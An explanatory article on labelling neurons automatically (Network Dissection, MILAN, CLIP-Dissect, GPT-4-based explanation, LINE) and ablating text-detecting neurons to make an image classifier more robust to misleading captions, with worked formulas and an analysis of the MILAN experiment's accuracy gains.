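# Removing neurons by their automated labels to restore a model's robustness without retraining

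## What are neurons, labels and ablation, and what does robustness mean here?

Removing neurons by their automated labels is a way to edit a trained neural network. A program writes a short description, or label, of what each neuron responds to. If a label names something the network should ignore, such as writing in a photograph, the person editing the network sets that neuron's output to zero, which is called ablation, and tests the network again without retraining it. The aim is robustness, which here means that the network stays accurate on inputs where a feature it used to rely on no longer reliably predicts the correct answer.

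The basic experiment comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a labelling procedure called MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons). One use of the labels was to find and delete text-detecting neurons in an image classifier.

### Neurons, activations and exemplars

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron, or unit, is a component of a layer that produces one number, called its activation, for a given input. In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, the component that people label is a channel, a small filter that applies the same function at every position in the image. A channel therefore produces a grid of activations rather than a single number. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues,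 2015) examines a network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each with a 13 by 13 grid. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so a high activation at the upper left means that the filter detected its pattern in that part of the image.

Given a photograph of a truck with a firm's name along its side, a channel that responds to lettering produces a grid with high values over the name and values close to zero over the sky, the road and the wheels. Yosinski and colleagues found text detectors in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although none of the 1,000 classes they used was text. They argue that these detectors form because lettering gives partial information that is useful for deciding the class later.

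The exemplars of a neuron are the inputs, or parts of inputs, that activate it most strongly. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on an image patch $x$, the exemplar set is

$$E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

where $\eta_i$ is a threshold. MILAN puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations and keeps 15 images per neuron, each with a mask that marks the region where the neuron fired.

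A label, or description, is a word or phrase that a program or person writes to describe what a neuron responds to. In the classifier that the MILAN experiment edited, channel 134 in the third block of layers got the label "words and letters". The paper presents this channel as selective for the text of "airline" and "truck" in particular, so the label is somewhat broader than what the channel responds to.

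Exemplars can also mislead because they show only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine strongest images all show dog faces. When they pointed a webcam at a scene with a flowered blanket, the channel also responded to the flowers, which nobody would have guessed from the nine images alone.

### Spurious features

The dataset for the MILAN experiment has ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each, and half of the images have the correct class name printed at the top left. A classifier trained on it can learn to recognize trucks by their appearance, by the printed word "truck", or by some of both. The printed name is a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it.

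*UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, gives the statistical half of this definition in symbols. An attribute $a$ is correlated with a class $y$ in the training data if

$$P_{tr}(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P_{tr}(Y = y).$$

If trucks are one of the ten classes, a training image picked at random shows a truck with probability 1/10. If the word "truck" appears in the corner, the probability rises to 1. Wheels also raise the probability. The inequality holds for every useful clue, good or bad, so a person has to judge that wheels are part of being a truck and a caption is not.

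Ordinary datasets contain such clues by accident. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives several examples. Most ImageNet photographs labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most labelled "tench" show a fisherman holding the fish. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-ray scans. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that rare words can be such clues in text.

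*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the closest real counterpart to the corner text. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard image collection had a source tag in the lower left corner, and one classifier had come to depend on it. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, rather than a neural network. A neural network tuned on the same collection responded to the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag made virtually no difference to it. But the network did use a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image. Finding out whether a given model relies on a correlation in the data therefore requires testing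 the model or looking inside it.

Training does little to discourage shortcuts. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a standard classifier first uses the spurious feature to fit most of its training examples correctly and confidently. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, then levels off on those examples, leaving little signal to teach the network the features that matter. The network ends up overfitting the minority of examples where the shortcut fails.

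Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network that relies on a strong shortcut can still have learned the right features. They used Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, in a version where 95% of the training images put waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, their network was right 73.8% of the time. When they put the test birds on plain grey, the same network scored 93.7% on the worse of the two bird types. It had learned to tell the birds apart, but the background was overriding what it had learned. This is encouraging for repairing a model by deletion, because if the right features are already there, removing the wrong one might be enough.

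### Ablation

To ablate a component is to remove its contribution while the model runs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a)$ for the output of a model $\mathcal{M}$ on input $x$ when the component $\mathcal{A}$ takes the value $a$ in place of its usual value $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and no other part of the model changes. Zero ablation is then

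$$\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, 0)$$

and mean ablation is

$$\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}\big(x,\ \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}[\mathcal{A}(X')]\big),$$

where the expectation is the component's average over inputs $X'$ from some reference set $\mathcal{D}$.

Zero ablation sets every cell in the lettering channel's grid to zero, while mean ablation sets every cell to the channel's average. The later layers then run as usual on the altered grid. Either method removes the channel in the sense that its value is now the same for every photograph, so it carries no information about the current one.

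Which value does less harm seems to depend on the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. In transformers, the design behind most language models, all components read from and write to a common stream of numbers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was the more disruptive choice there, as its researchers had expected. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found the opposite in small convolutional image classifiers, where zeroing channels did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. This evidence makes the MILAN experiment's use of zeros on a convolutional network defensible, but zeroing can still disturb later layers in ways unrelated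 to the feature the editor wants to remove.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that removing as few as 20 units (neurons) from a scene classifier could destroy its ability to detect a class. Keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 in the same layer left accuracy on the class mostly intact. Researchers usually ablate a component to learn what it does from the resulting damage. When the goal is robustness, ablation should instead disrupt the model's use of the shortcut and raise accuracy on misleading inputs.

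### What "without retraining" rules out

"Without retraining" means that the network's weights are not updated after the edit. The edit itself can be written as a weight change that zeroes the weights through which later layers read the deleted channel, but the rest of the network gets no further training to adapt to the deletion.

Fitting only the last layer also counts as retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues do this in Deep Feature Reweighting, which keeps all earlier layers fixed and refits the last one on a small set of images in which the spurious correlation does not hold. The fit amounts to a logistic regression and takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for large ImageNet models. It is an obvious alternative to deletion, since both methods are based on the idea that the network already contains the useful features. Refitting may not be enough, though. In *Is Last Layer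 Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried it on medical data and concluded that a refitted model can do better on its worst group and still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

"Without retraining" still allows the editor to use data. An editor may use a validation set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training, to decide which neurons to delete and how many. In the MILAN experiment, the researchers removed each text neuron on its own, recorded how far validation accuracy fell, and then deleted neurons cumulatively, starting with the least important. None of these steps changes the weights. However, if the validation set includes images with misleading text, the editor has used knowledge of the failure that the edit is meant to fix, and such images may not be available in practice.

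### Two senses of "adversarial"

In most of the work on deleting labelled neurons, an adversarial test set is a set of inputs built so that a spurious feature points to the wrong answer. The MILAN test images each have a random class name in the corner. If the names are drawn evenly from the ten classes, the name matches the image only one time in ten, so a network that relies on it will mostly be wrong. A person can see and name what has changed in these images. Typographic attacks on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, also fit this definition, even though someone places the misleading word on purpose.

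Elsewhere in machine learning, "adversarial" more often refers to tiny changes in pixel values computed to fool a model. Yosinski and colleagues credit Szegedy and others with showing in 2013 that imperceptibly small changes can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. A typical way to find such a change is to follow the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel slightly to move the network's output most. The result is structured noise that doesn't match any object, word or texture a labelling program could be expected to name, so there is no obvious set of neurons to look for.

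The main deletion experiments test robustness to misleading features, so a gain on images with wrong captions is no evidence that the network better resists computed pixel changes.

### Attention heads and sparse features

Researchers can also label and remove attention heads. A transformer handles its input as a series of positions, which may hold pieces of text or patches of an image, and an attention head moves information between those positions. For instance, one head might carry information from the patches that contain a written word to the position that the model uses to produce its answer.

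A sparse feature is a direction in a model's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. These directions are found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active features. Researchers use sparse features because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, like the channel for dog faces and flowers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) add that attention heads are also polysemantic, and they see no natural way to divide a network into meaningful parts based on its architecture.

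The same ablation formulas apply whether Li and Janson's component $\mathcal{A}$ is a single neuron, a direction, an attention head or an entire layer. Zero-ablating a sparse feature means subtracting its direction's contribution from the activations and leaving the rest unchanged.

### The procedure in four steps

1. Label. A program collects the exemplars of every neuron in the chosen layers and writes a description of each neuron.
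2. Filter by meaning. The editor decides which feature is spurious and keeps the neurons whose descriptions mention it. For the corner text, the filter was any description containing "text", "word" or "letter".
3. Remove. The editor ablates the selected neurons, all together or one after another in an order fixed with validation data.
4. Re-test. The edited network runs on the adversarial test set, where in the MILAN experiment the deletion of 13 neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

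In the second step, a person makes the judgement about wheels and captions, which is why the labels need to be in words. An importance score can be used to find neurons that a network can do without, but not to tell whether a neuron responds to captions or to wheels.

The re-test also helps check the labels. If accuracy on misleading images rises, that is some evidence that the deleted neurons carried the spurious feature. If it does not rise, the label may have been wrong, or it may have been right but other neurons carried the same information. The editor also has to test on ordinary images, since a deletion that stops a network from reading captions may also stop it from recognising a class.

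## How does a program describe a neuron in words?

Every labelling program starts from a record of which inputs make a neuron fire, but the programs get their words from different sources. The oldest ones pick from a fixed list of concepts that people have marked in photographs. MILAN writes descriptions in the style of the human annotators it learned from, and newer programs use a large general model, such as CLIP or GPT-4, that connects words with pictures or text. The source of the words determines whether a program can label a neuron "text", which matters to someone who wants to delete the neurons that respond to captions.

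### Matching a neuron to a marked region

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat each channel as if it were meant to outline one kind of thing in a picture. They built a dataset, Broden, by merging several image collections in which most of the images are labelled pixel by pixel. The labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

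The program runs the network on Broden and collects the activations of channel $k$ at every position in every image. It then sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed. For each image $x$ it enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the picture and keeps the area above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the area that Broden marks as concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

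$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

In an invented example, the channel's masks cover 1,000 pixels across the dataset, "truck" covers 2,000, and 300 pixels belong to both. The union is 2,700 pixels, so the IoU is 300/2,700, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and they use the best-scoring concept as the label.

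That threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it when about 8% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues wanted to rank networks, and they report that moving the threshold changes how many channels count as detectors but not the ranking. The threshold matters more to someone editing a network, because it determines which channels get the label and are therefore candidates for deletion.

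They also checked whether it makes sense to label single channels. They took a layer of 256 channels and mixed the channels with a random rotation, which keeps all the information in the layer. The mixed version had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors. In that network, at least, individual channels matched nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary combinations of channels did.

The method can only choose labels from Broden's list of concepts, so a channel that responds to something else scores badly or gets the nearest available word. For example, a person described one channel as "horizontal lines", but the method labeled it "crosswalk".

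### Combining concepts into formulas

A neuron may respond to several listed concepts, or to one concept only under some condition. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the overlap score but lets the label be a logical formula built with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron's label was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The program uses beam search because there are far too many possible formulas to try. It starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then extends each of these with further concepts, scores the longer formulas, keeps the best ten, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

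For example, the best single label for unit 106 in that layer was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excludes football fields reached 0.17. The neuron detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label available.

Formulas are still limited to the concepts in Broden, however. Another neuron was labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes little sense without the pictures. They all show vertical rails, but Broden has no entry for those. A keyword search of the labels for "rails" would have missed this neuron, and a search for "autobus" would have returned it for the wrong reason. The researchers also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged 31% of the neurons polysemantic.

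Mu and Andreas applied the same procedure to a text model that decided whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were common words, parts of speech and the degree of word overlap between the sentences. One neuron pushed the model towards "contradiction" when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. The image classifier tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with well-fitting formulas (a correlation of 0.31), whereas the text model tended to be less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). Mu and Andreas suggest that if a few simple word rules can summarise a neuron in such a task, the neuron is probably relying on a spurious correlation. An editor hopes to use labels to find neurons like these.

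Later work has found other limits. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and they extend the method to several ranges of activation. Beam search can also miss the best formula, so *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses an exact search to find it. Both extensions still need images with marked regions, and *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron descriptions, notes that the original method mainly suits convolutional networks.

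### MILAN: writing a caption for a set of regions

MILAN starts from a neuron's 15 masked exemplars and searches for a phrase that describes what the highlighted regions have in common, without using a list of concepts. The phrase should also be informative. "Objects" is true of almost any set of photographs, so it is of very little use to someone deciding which neurons to remove.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* turns this into a score for each candidate description $d$ of an exemplar set $E$:

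$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person shown these regions would write $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would write $d$ about any neuron. The second term lowers the score of phrases that fit any neuron. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. At full weight, it also penalizes ordinary words like "the", which are common in all descriptions, and the output stops reading like English.

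MILAN estimates each probability with a separate trained model. For $p(d \mid E)$ it uses a captioning model adapted from Show, Attend and Tell, which captions single photographs. MILAN runs each exemplar through an image classifier and collects features from early and late layers, so that the features capture colours and edges as well as whole objects. It pools the features within the mask into one vector per image. A small recurrent network then generates a description word by word while weighing the 15 vectors. For $p(d)$ MILAN uses a text-only language model trained on human descriptions.

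MILAN can't score every possible phrase, so it runs beam search on the captioning model to get 50 likely candidates, computes the full score for each, and outputs the one with the highest score. It can't output a good description that isn't among those 50.

An invented example shows how the reranking works. Say a neuron's exemplars all show lettering. The captioning model gives "objects" a probability of 0.10 and "words and letters" 0.08, so on captioning alone "objects" would win. But people write "objects" about many neurons and "words and letters" about few, so let $p(d)$ be 0.08 for the first phrase and 0.002 for the second. With natural logarithms:

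$$\text{objects:}\quad \ln 0.10 - 0.2 \ln 0.08 = -2.303 + 0.505 \approx -1.80$$

$$\text{words and letters:}\quad \ln 0.08 - 0.2 \ln 0.002 = -2.526 + 1.243 \approx -1.28$$

The more specific phrase wins. With these numbers any $\lambda$ above about 0.06 would have been enough to reverse the order.

#### The human descriptions behind it

Both models need examples of how people describe sets of image regions, but ordinary caption datasets describe one whole scene at a time, so the MILAN researchers collected their own examples. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision networks, including classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer. For each neuron, three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, described its exemplars, which gave about 60,000 descriptions in total.

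The annotators passed a short test, then summarized everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence. They took about 30 seconds per neuron and were paid 8 cents for each. For one neuron, the three answers were "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". A fixed list might well have an entry for shirts or for trees, but not for whatever plaid shirts and bushes have in common.

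MILAN's descriptions are shorter and less varied than the human ones. On neurons from networks held out of training, they averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with about 4,600. The smaller vocabulary makes the labels easier to search by keyword, but it also means that MILAN will sometimes describe an unfamiliar feature in familiar words.

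The paper gives examples of labelling mistakes. MILAN gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that responded to brass instruments and other yellow and green things. It gave "similar color patterns" for a neuron that a person described as "sea life". It labelled a crowd detector "athletes", describing the scene around the highlighted region instead of the region itself. For another neuron, which a person described as "sign or monument, keyboard", MILAN wrote "Sewer cover, text on a sign" and then repeated the last phrase until it ran out of space. A search for caption readers that filters labels by the word "text" would select that neuron, even though text is at most part of what it responds to.

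MILAN does not check the phrase it selects against new images, and it outputs its best candidate even when that label is wrong. Its agreement with human annotators does not establish that a given label is correct.

### CLIP-Dissect: replacing the annotators with CLIP

CLIP can score how well any image fits any word. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses those scores in place of human marks or captions. It needs a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common in English, and a set of probe images, which can be any unlabelled photographs. It works in three steps.

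1. CLIP scores every probe image against every word. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per word.
2. The network under study runs on the same images. For each neuron, the program records one number per image, the average of the neuron's activation grid.
3. The program compares the neuron's list of numbers with each column of the table and picks the word whose column fits best.

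If a channel responds to lettering, it should be most active on the photographs that CLIP scores highly for "text".

The comparison in the third step matters a good deal. Plain cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point the same way, did poorly in their tests, and they suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. They settled on a score that resembles MILAN's:

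$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x} \log\big(1 + p(x \in B)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

$B$ is the unknown set of images that show the neuron's concept, and $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the word $t$ for image $x$. An image contributes $\log p(t \mid x)$ if it certainly belongs to $B$ and nothing if it certainly doesn't. The program sets $p(x \in B)$ to 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, lowers it gradually to 0.97 for the hundredth most activating image, and ignores the rest. The last term, with $\lambda = 1$ here, penalises words that would fit most other neurons in the same layer.

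The program requires no training, and it labelled five layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in under four minutes. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours. The program can also name things that none of the probe images show. When the probe images contained no birds, it still correctly labelled one neuron as detecting the little blue heron, based on pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. MILAN would be unlikely to do this because it learned from people's descriptions, and people don't describe what isn't in the picture.

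The example most relevant to the caption problem comes from a larger classifier, where an early neuron responds to text and labels. Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect identified this neuron and MILAN did not. This is only one neuron, but it shows that the choice of labeller can change which neurons are selected for deletion.

CLIP-Dissect averages the activation grid, which discards where in the image the neuron fired. If lettering always appears on trucks in the probe images, "truck" and "text" may be hard to tell apart, whereas MILAN's masks would highlight the letters. Oikarinen and Weng call this loss the method's main limitation. They also warn that it may fail on images that CLIP handles badly, such as astronomical ones, and that a single word cannot capture a neuron that does different things at different activation levels.

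CLIP also lets an editor search for neurons by description. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) crop each neuron's exemplars to the relevant part, pass them through CLIP and average the results, which places each neuron in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. An editor can then type a description of the unwanted feature and get back the nearest neurons without labelling the rest. The method can also label neurons from a preset list, leaving a neuron unlabelled if nothing on the list is close enough.

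### Explaining, simulating and scoring neurons in language models

For a neuron in a language model, the exemplars are passages of text instead of image regions, with an activation for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe the neurons of the older and much smaller GPT-2.

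The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* sets out the three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 receives passages along with the neuron's activations on them and writes a short description.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 predicts how a neuron that fits the description would activate.
3. Score. The program compares the predicted activations with the real ones, and the closer the match, the higher the score.

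InfoQ (2023) reproduces a sample explanation, which says that a neuron's main function is to "find phrases related to community". Given the sentence "The residents' association met on Tuesday", a simulator working from that explanation might predict high activations on "residents" and "association" and low ones elsewhere. If the real neuron fires on "association" but not on "residents", the explanation's score drops, which suggests that it is too broad. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect have no comparable simulation step.

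Researchers can also use the score to improve a weak explanation. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then revising the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them, raised scores. Most of the explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons still scored poorly.

A high-scoring description predicts when the neuron fires, but it doesn't reveal what the neuron does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. Deleting it would have different consequences in each case, but the label would be the same. The summary adds that even a high-scoring explanation may do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation. This is a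 problem for someone editing a model to cope with unfamiliar inputs.

### LINE: guessing, drawing and guessing again

One way to test a label for an image neuron is to generate new pictures of what the label names and check whether the neuron responds. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to label neurons. It needs the neuron's activations but not the network's weights. A small ready-made language model suggests concepts, and a ready-made image generator draws them.

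LINE keeps a scoreboard of concepts for each neuron. To fill it, the program runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network and takes the five class names with the highest scores plus five at random. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The language model reads the scoreboard and suggests a new concept of one to three words.
2. The image generator draws five pictures of it, with varied lighting and camera angles.
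3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept and its score go on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model suggests a more general concept based on the top three. LINE scores that too, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label. MAIA, an earlier system, also connects a language model to image tools, but lets the model choose how to use them.

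Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for one neuron in a scene classifier. The best starting concepts were "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the second round the language model tried "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third it tried "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. No concept in the later rounds scored nearly as high. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

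The record also shows some weaknesses. Three of the ten rounds repeated concepts already on the scoreboard. After "weightlifting", the remaining suggestions were all bars, weights and similar things, and the search never returned to whatever had made the neuron respond to pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE can follow one direction and neglect the others when a neuron is polysemantic. An editor who deleted this neuron to stop a model relying on gym equipment might also damage its recognition of pool halls, and could not tell this from the label.

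The starting list strongly influences the labels, even though the search is open-ended. On average, the language model's suggestions supplied the winning label for only a quarter of neurons, and the rest kept a name from the starting list. The search also failed on a feature related to graduation clothing, which the researchers attributed partly to unrelated starting concepts. No ImageNet class is text itself, so to label a neuron that responds to lettering, LINE would probably have to start from objects that often have writing on them.

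The image generator is another limitation. If it can't draw a concept properly, as happened with "weighted axis", the score is weak evidence about the neuron. Generating the images also takes 88% of the computing time.

#### Removing the named thing from the picture

A high score on generated pictures shows that a concept can activate the neuron, but not that the concept is what activates it in real photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and instructed an image-editing model to remove the thing named in the label. They then measured the neuron's activation again, leaving the network unchanged.

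When the editor removed a volcano from a photograph, the activation of the "volcano" neuron fell almost to zero. The same happened with a "steam train" neuron, and altering or removing a barometer lowered the activation of a third neuron. These edits are better evidence than a match between a word and a set of exemplars, because they leave most of the scene unchanged. A neuron that responded to the mountains and sky instead of the volcano should have kept firing.

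The researchers also show cases where the check went wrong. For two neurons, some of the edited pictures still contained the object. For a third neuron, the editor changed unrelated parts of the scene, and the activation went up in one of the six pictures. They conclude that someone has to look at the pictures before trusting the numbers.

The edited image sometimes has a different resolution from the original, which can lower the activation by itself. This error makes labels look better than they are, since the activation should also drop when a label is correct. Removing a different object from the same photograph would be a useful control, because the activation should then stay about the same. Even without this error, a drop shows only that the neuron responds to volcanoes in these photographs, not that it ignores everything else.

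The same check would suit the lettering channel well, because erasing the firm's name from the side of a truck is a small edit. If the channel stops activating while the truck remains, that is good evidence for the label "words and letters".

### What each labeller depends on

| Labeller | Preset vocabulary? | Human data collected for labelling? | Tests its own label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Yes, the concepts in Broden | Yes, marked image regions, but no training | No, it only measures overlap on the images used to choose the label |
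| Compositional Explanations | Yes, combined into formulas | Yes, marked regions for images | No, as above |
| MILAN | No | Yes, about 60,000 descriptions used for training | No |
| CLIP-Dissect | Yes, but any word list will do | No | No |
| Bills and colleagues' method | No | No | Yes, by simulating activations |
| LINE | Only to start the search | No | Yes, on newly drawn images, with a separate editing check on some neurons |

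MILAN is the only one of the six that trains a model on human descriptions of neurons. The other five still depend on human data indirectly, since CLIP, GPT-4 and image generators all learned from pictures and text that people made. LINE and CLIP-Dissect may therefore struggle with specialised material, such as medical or astronomical images, because the general models they use were trained on much less of it. To find the neurons that respond to metal tokens in its X-rays, a hospital might do better to train a labeller on a few thousand descriptions from its own radiologists.

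## How much accuracy did the first experiment recover?

The MILAN researchers deleted 13 neurons from an image classifier and raised its accuracy on misleadingly captioned photographs from 58.8% to 63.7%. The same network scored 69.9% without the misleading captions, so the deletions recovered about 44% of the lost accuracy. But the researchers chose the number 13 by looking at results on the test photographs. With a stopping rule that someone editing a network could use in practice, they deleted 8 neurons and recovered about 28%.

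It is harder to say how much of the recovered accuracy is due to the labels. Removing neurons by label works much better than the experiment's one control, but the experiment leaves out several other controls that would make the evidence for the labels much stronger.

### Building a network with a known shortcut

The dataset in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* imitates an attack that Goh and others described in 2021, in which a model mistakes an apple for an iPod because "iPod" is written on it. The researchers who built the dataset printed the class names on the photographs, so they knew exactly which ones had a caption and what it said. Someone repairing a real model rarely knows this much about its shortcut.

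The researchers set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 training photographs for validation and kept 9,000 for training. Half of the training photographs have captions, so about half of the validation photographs should too, and those captions are always right.

They then trained a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional classifier, from random starting weights. Training ran for at most 100 passes through the data and stopped early if the loss on the validation photographs went four passes without improving. Early stopping usually keeps a network from memorising its training data, but it could not discourage caption reading here because captions were as reliable in the validation set as in the training set.

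The test set, where the captions are random, has 100 photographs per class from ImageNet's validation images. A network that relied only on captions would get about 10% of these right. This one got 58.8%, so it had also learned a good deal about the objects, as expected, since half of its training photographs had no caption. This makes the experiment a fairly easy test of deletion, because a network that had learned only captions would have no other way to classify the photographs once its caption neurons were gone.

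The comparison figure of 69.9% is this same network's score on photographs without misleading text. A network trained without captions might score higher, since every training photograph would have pushed it to learn what the objects look like. The gap of 11.1 points measures only the harm that wrong captions do at test time. If captions in training also kept the network from learning some useful features, deleting neurons can't add them.

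### From 1,024 neurons to a ranked list of 300

MILAN described the 1,024 channels in the first convolutional layer and the four groups of layers that follow it. In a standard ResNet18, these have 64, 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so half of the neurons studied are in the last group.

The keyword search for text neurons picked out 300 of the 1,024 descriptions, or 29%. The paper takes this as confirmation that a substantial part of the network's capacity was used to identify the printed names. That may be right, but there is no baseline count for comparison, and some of the 300 would probably have been there even if no names had been printed on the training photographs. Yosinski and colleagues found text detectors in a network trained on photographs without added names, and the MILAN paper itself shows a neuron labelled "Text on a sign, text on a web page, text on a menu" in a ResNet18 trained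 on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Another experiment in the same paper includes a suitable comparison. The researchers ran MILAN on classifiers trained on either ordinary ImageNet or a version with people's faces blurred. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", then inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 213 neurons selective for human faces in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred faces, a reduction of only a third. A similar comparison for the caption experiment would require training a second ResNet18 on the same ten classes without printed names and counting its text neurons. The paper reports no such count, and for the caption experiment it mentions only the keyword search, not inspection by hand.

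To decide which of the 300 to delete first, the researchers gave each neuron $i$ an importance score:

$$I_i = A_{val} - A_{val}^{(-i)}$$

Here $A_{val}$ is the accuracy of the intact network on the validation photographs, and $A_{val}^{(-i)}$ is its accuracy with only neuron $i$ removed. For example, if the intact network got 900 of the 1,000 photographs right and the network without neuron $i$ got 898, the score would be 0.2 percentage points. A negative score means the network does better without the neuron.

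They deleted the neurons cumulatively, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measured accuracy on the randomly captioned photographs after each deletion. Their plot covers only the first 25 deletions. Accuracy peaked when the network still had 287 of its 300 text-labelled neurons.

### The recovered fraction

The recovered fraction is the accuracy that an edit gains, divided by the accuracy lost between clean and adversarial inputs:

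$$R = \frac{A_{edit} - A_{adv}}{A_{clean} - A_{adv}}$$

For the 13 deletions, this gives

$$R = \frac{63.7 - 58.8}{69.9 - 58.8} = \frac{4.9}{11.1} \approx 0.44,$$

and for the 8 deletions,

$$R = \frac{61.9 - 58.8}{69.9 - 58.8} = \frac{3.1}{11.1} \approx 0.28.$$

The paper reports the accuracies and the gains but not these fractions, which follow from them by arithmetic.

| Network | Photographs | Accuracy | Gain in points | Recovered fraction |
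|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Random captions | 58.8% | – | – |
| 8 text-labelled neurons deleted | Random captions | 61.9% | 3.1 | 28% |
| 13 text-labelled neurons deleted | Random captions | 63.7% | 4.9 | 44% |
| Neurons deleted from a ranking of all 1,024 | Random captions | Below 59.8% | Under 1 | Under 9% |
| Unedited | No misleading captions | 69.9% | – | – |

Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 63.7%, a net gain of 49 correctly classified photographs out of 1,000. MIT's own news article about the work, *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, rounds this gain of 4.9 percentage points to a "5 percent increase". Relative to the starting accuracy, the increase is about 8%. The paper also describes it as a 12% reduction in the error rate, because errors fell from 41.2% of the photographs to 36.3%.

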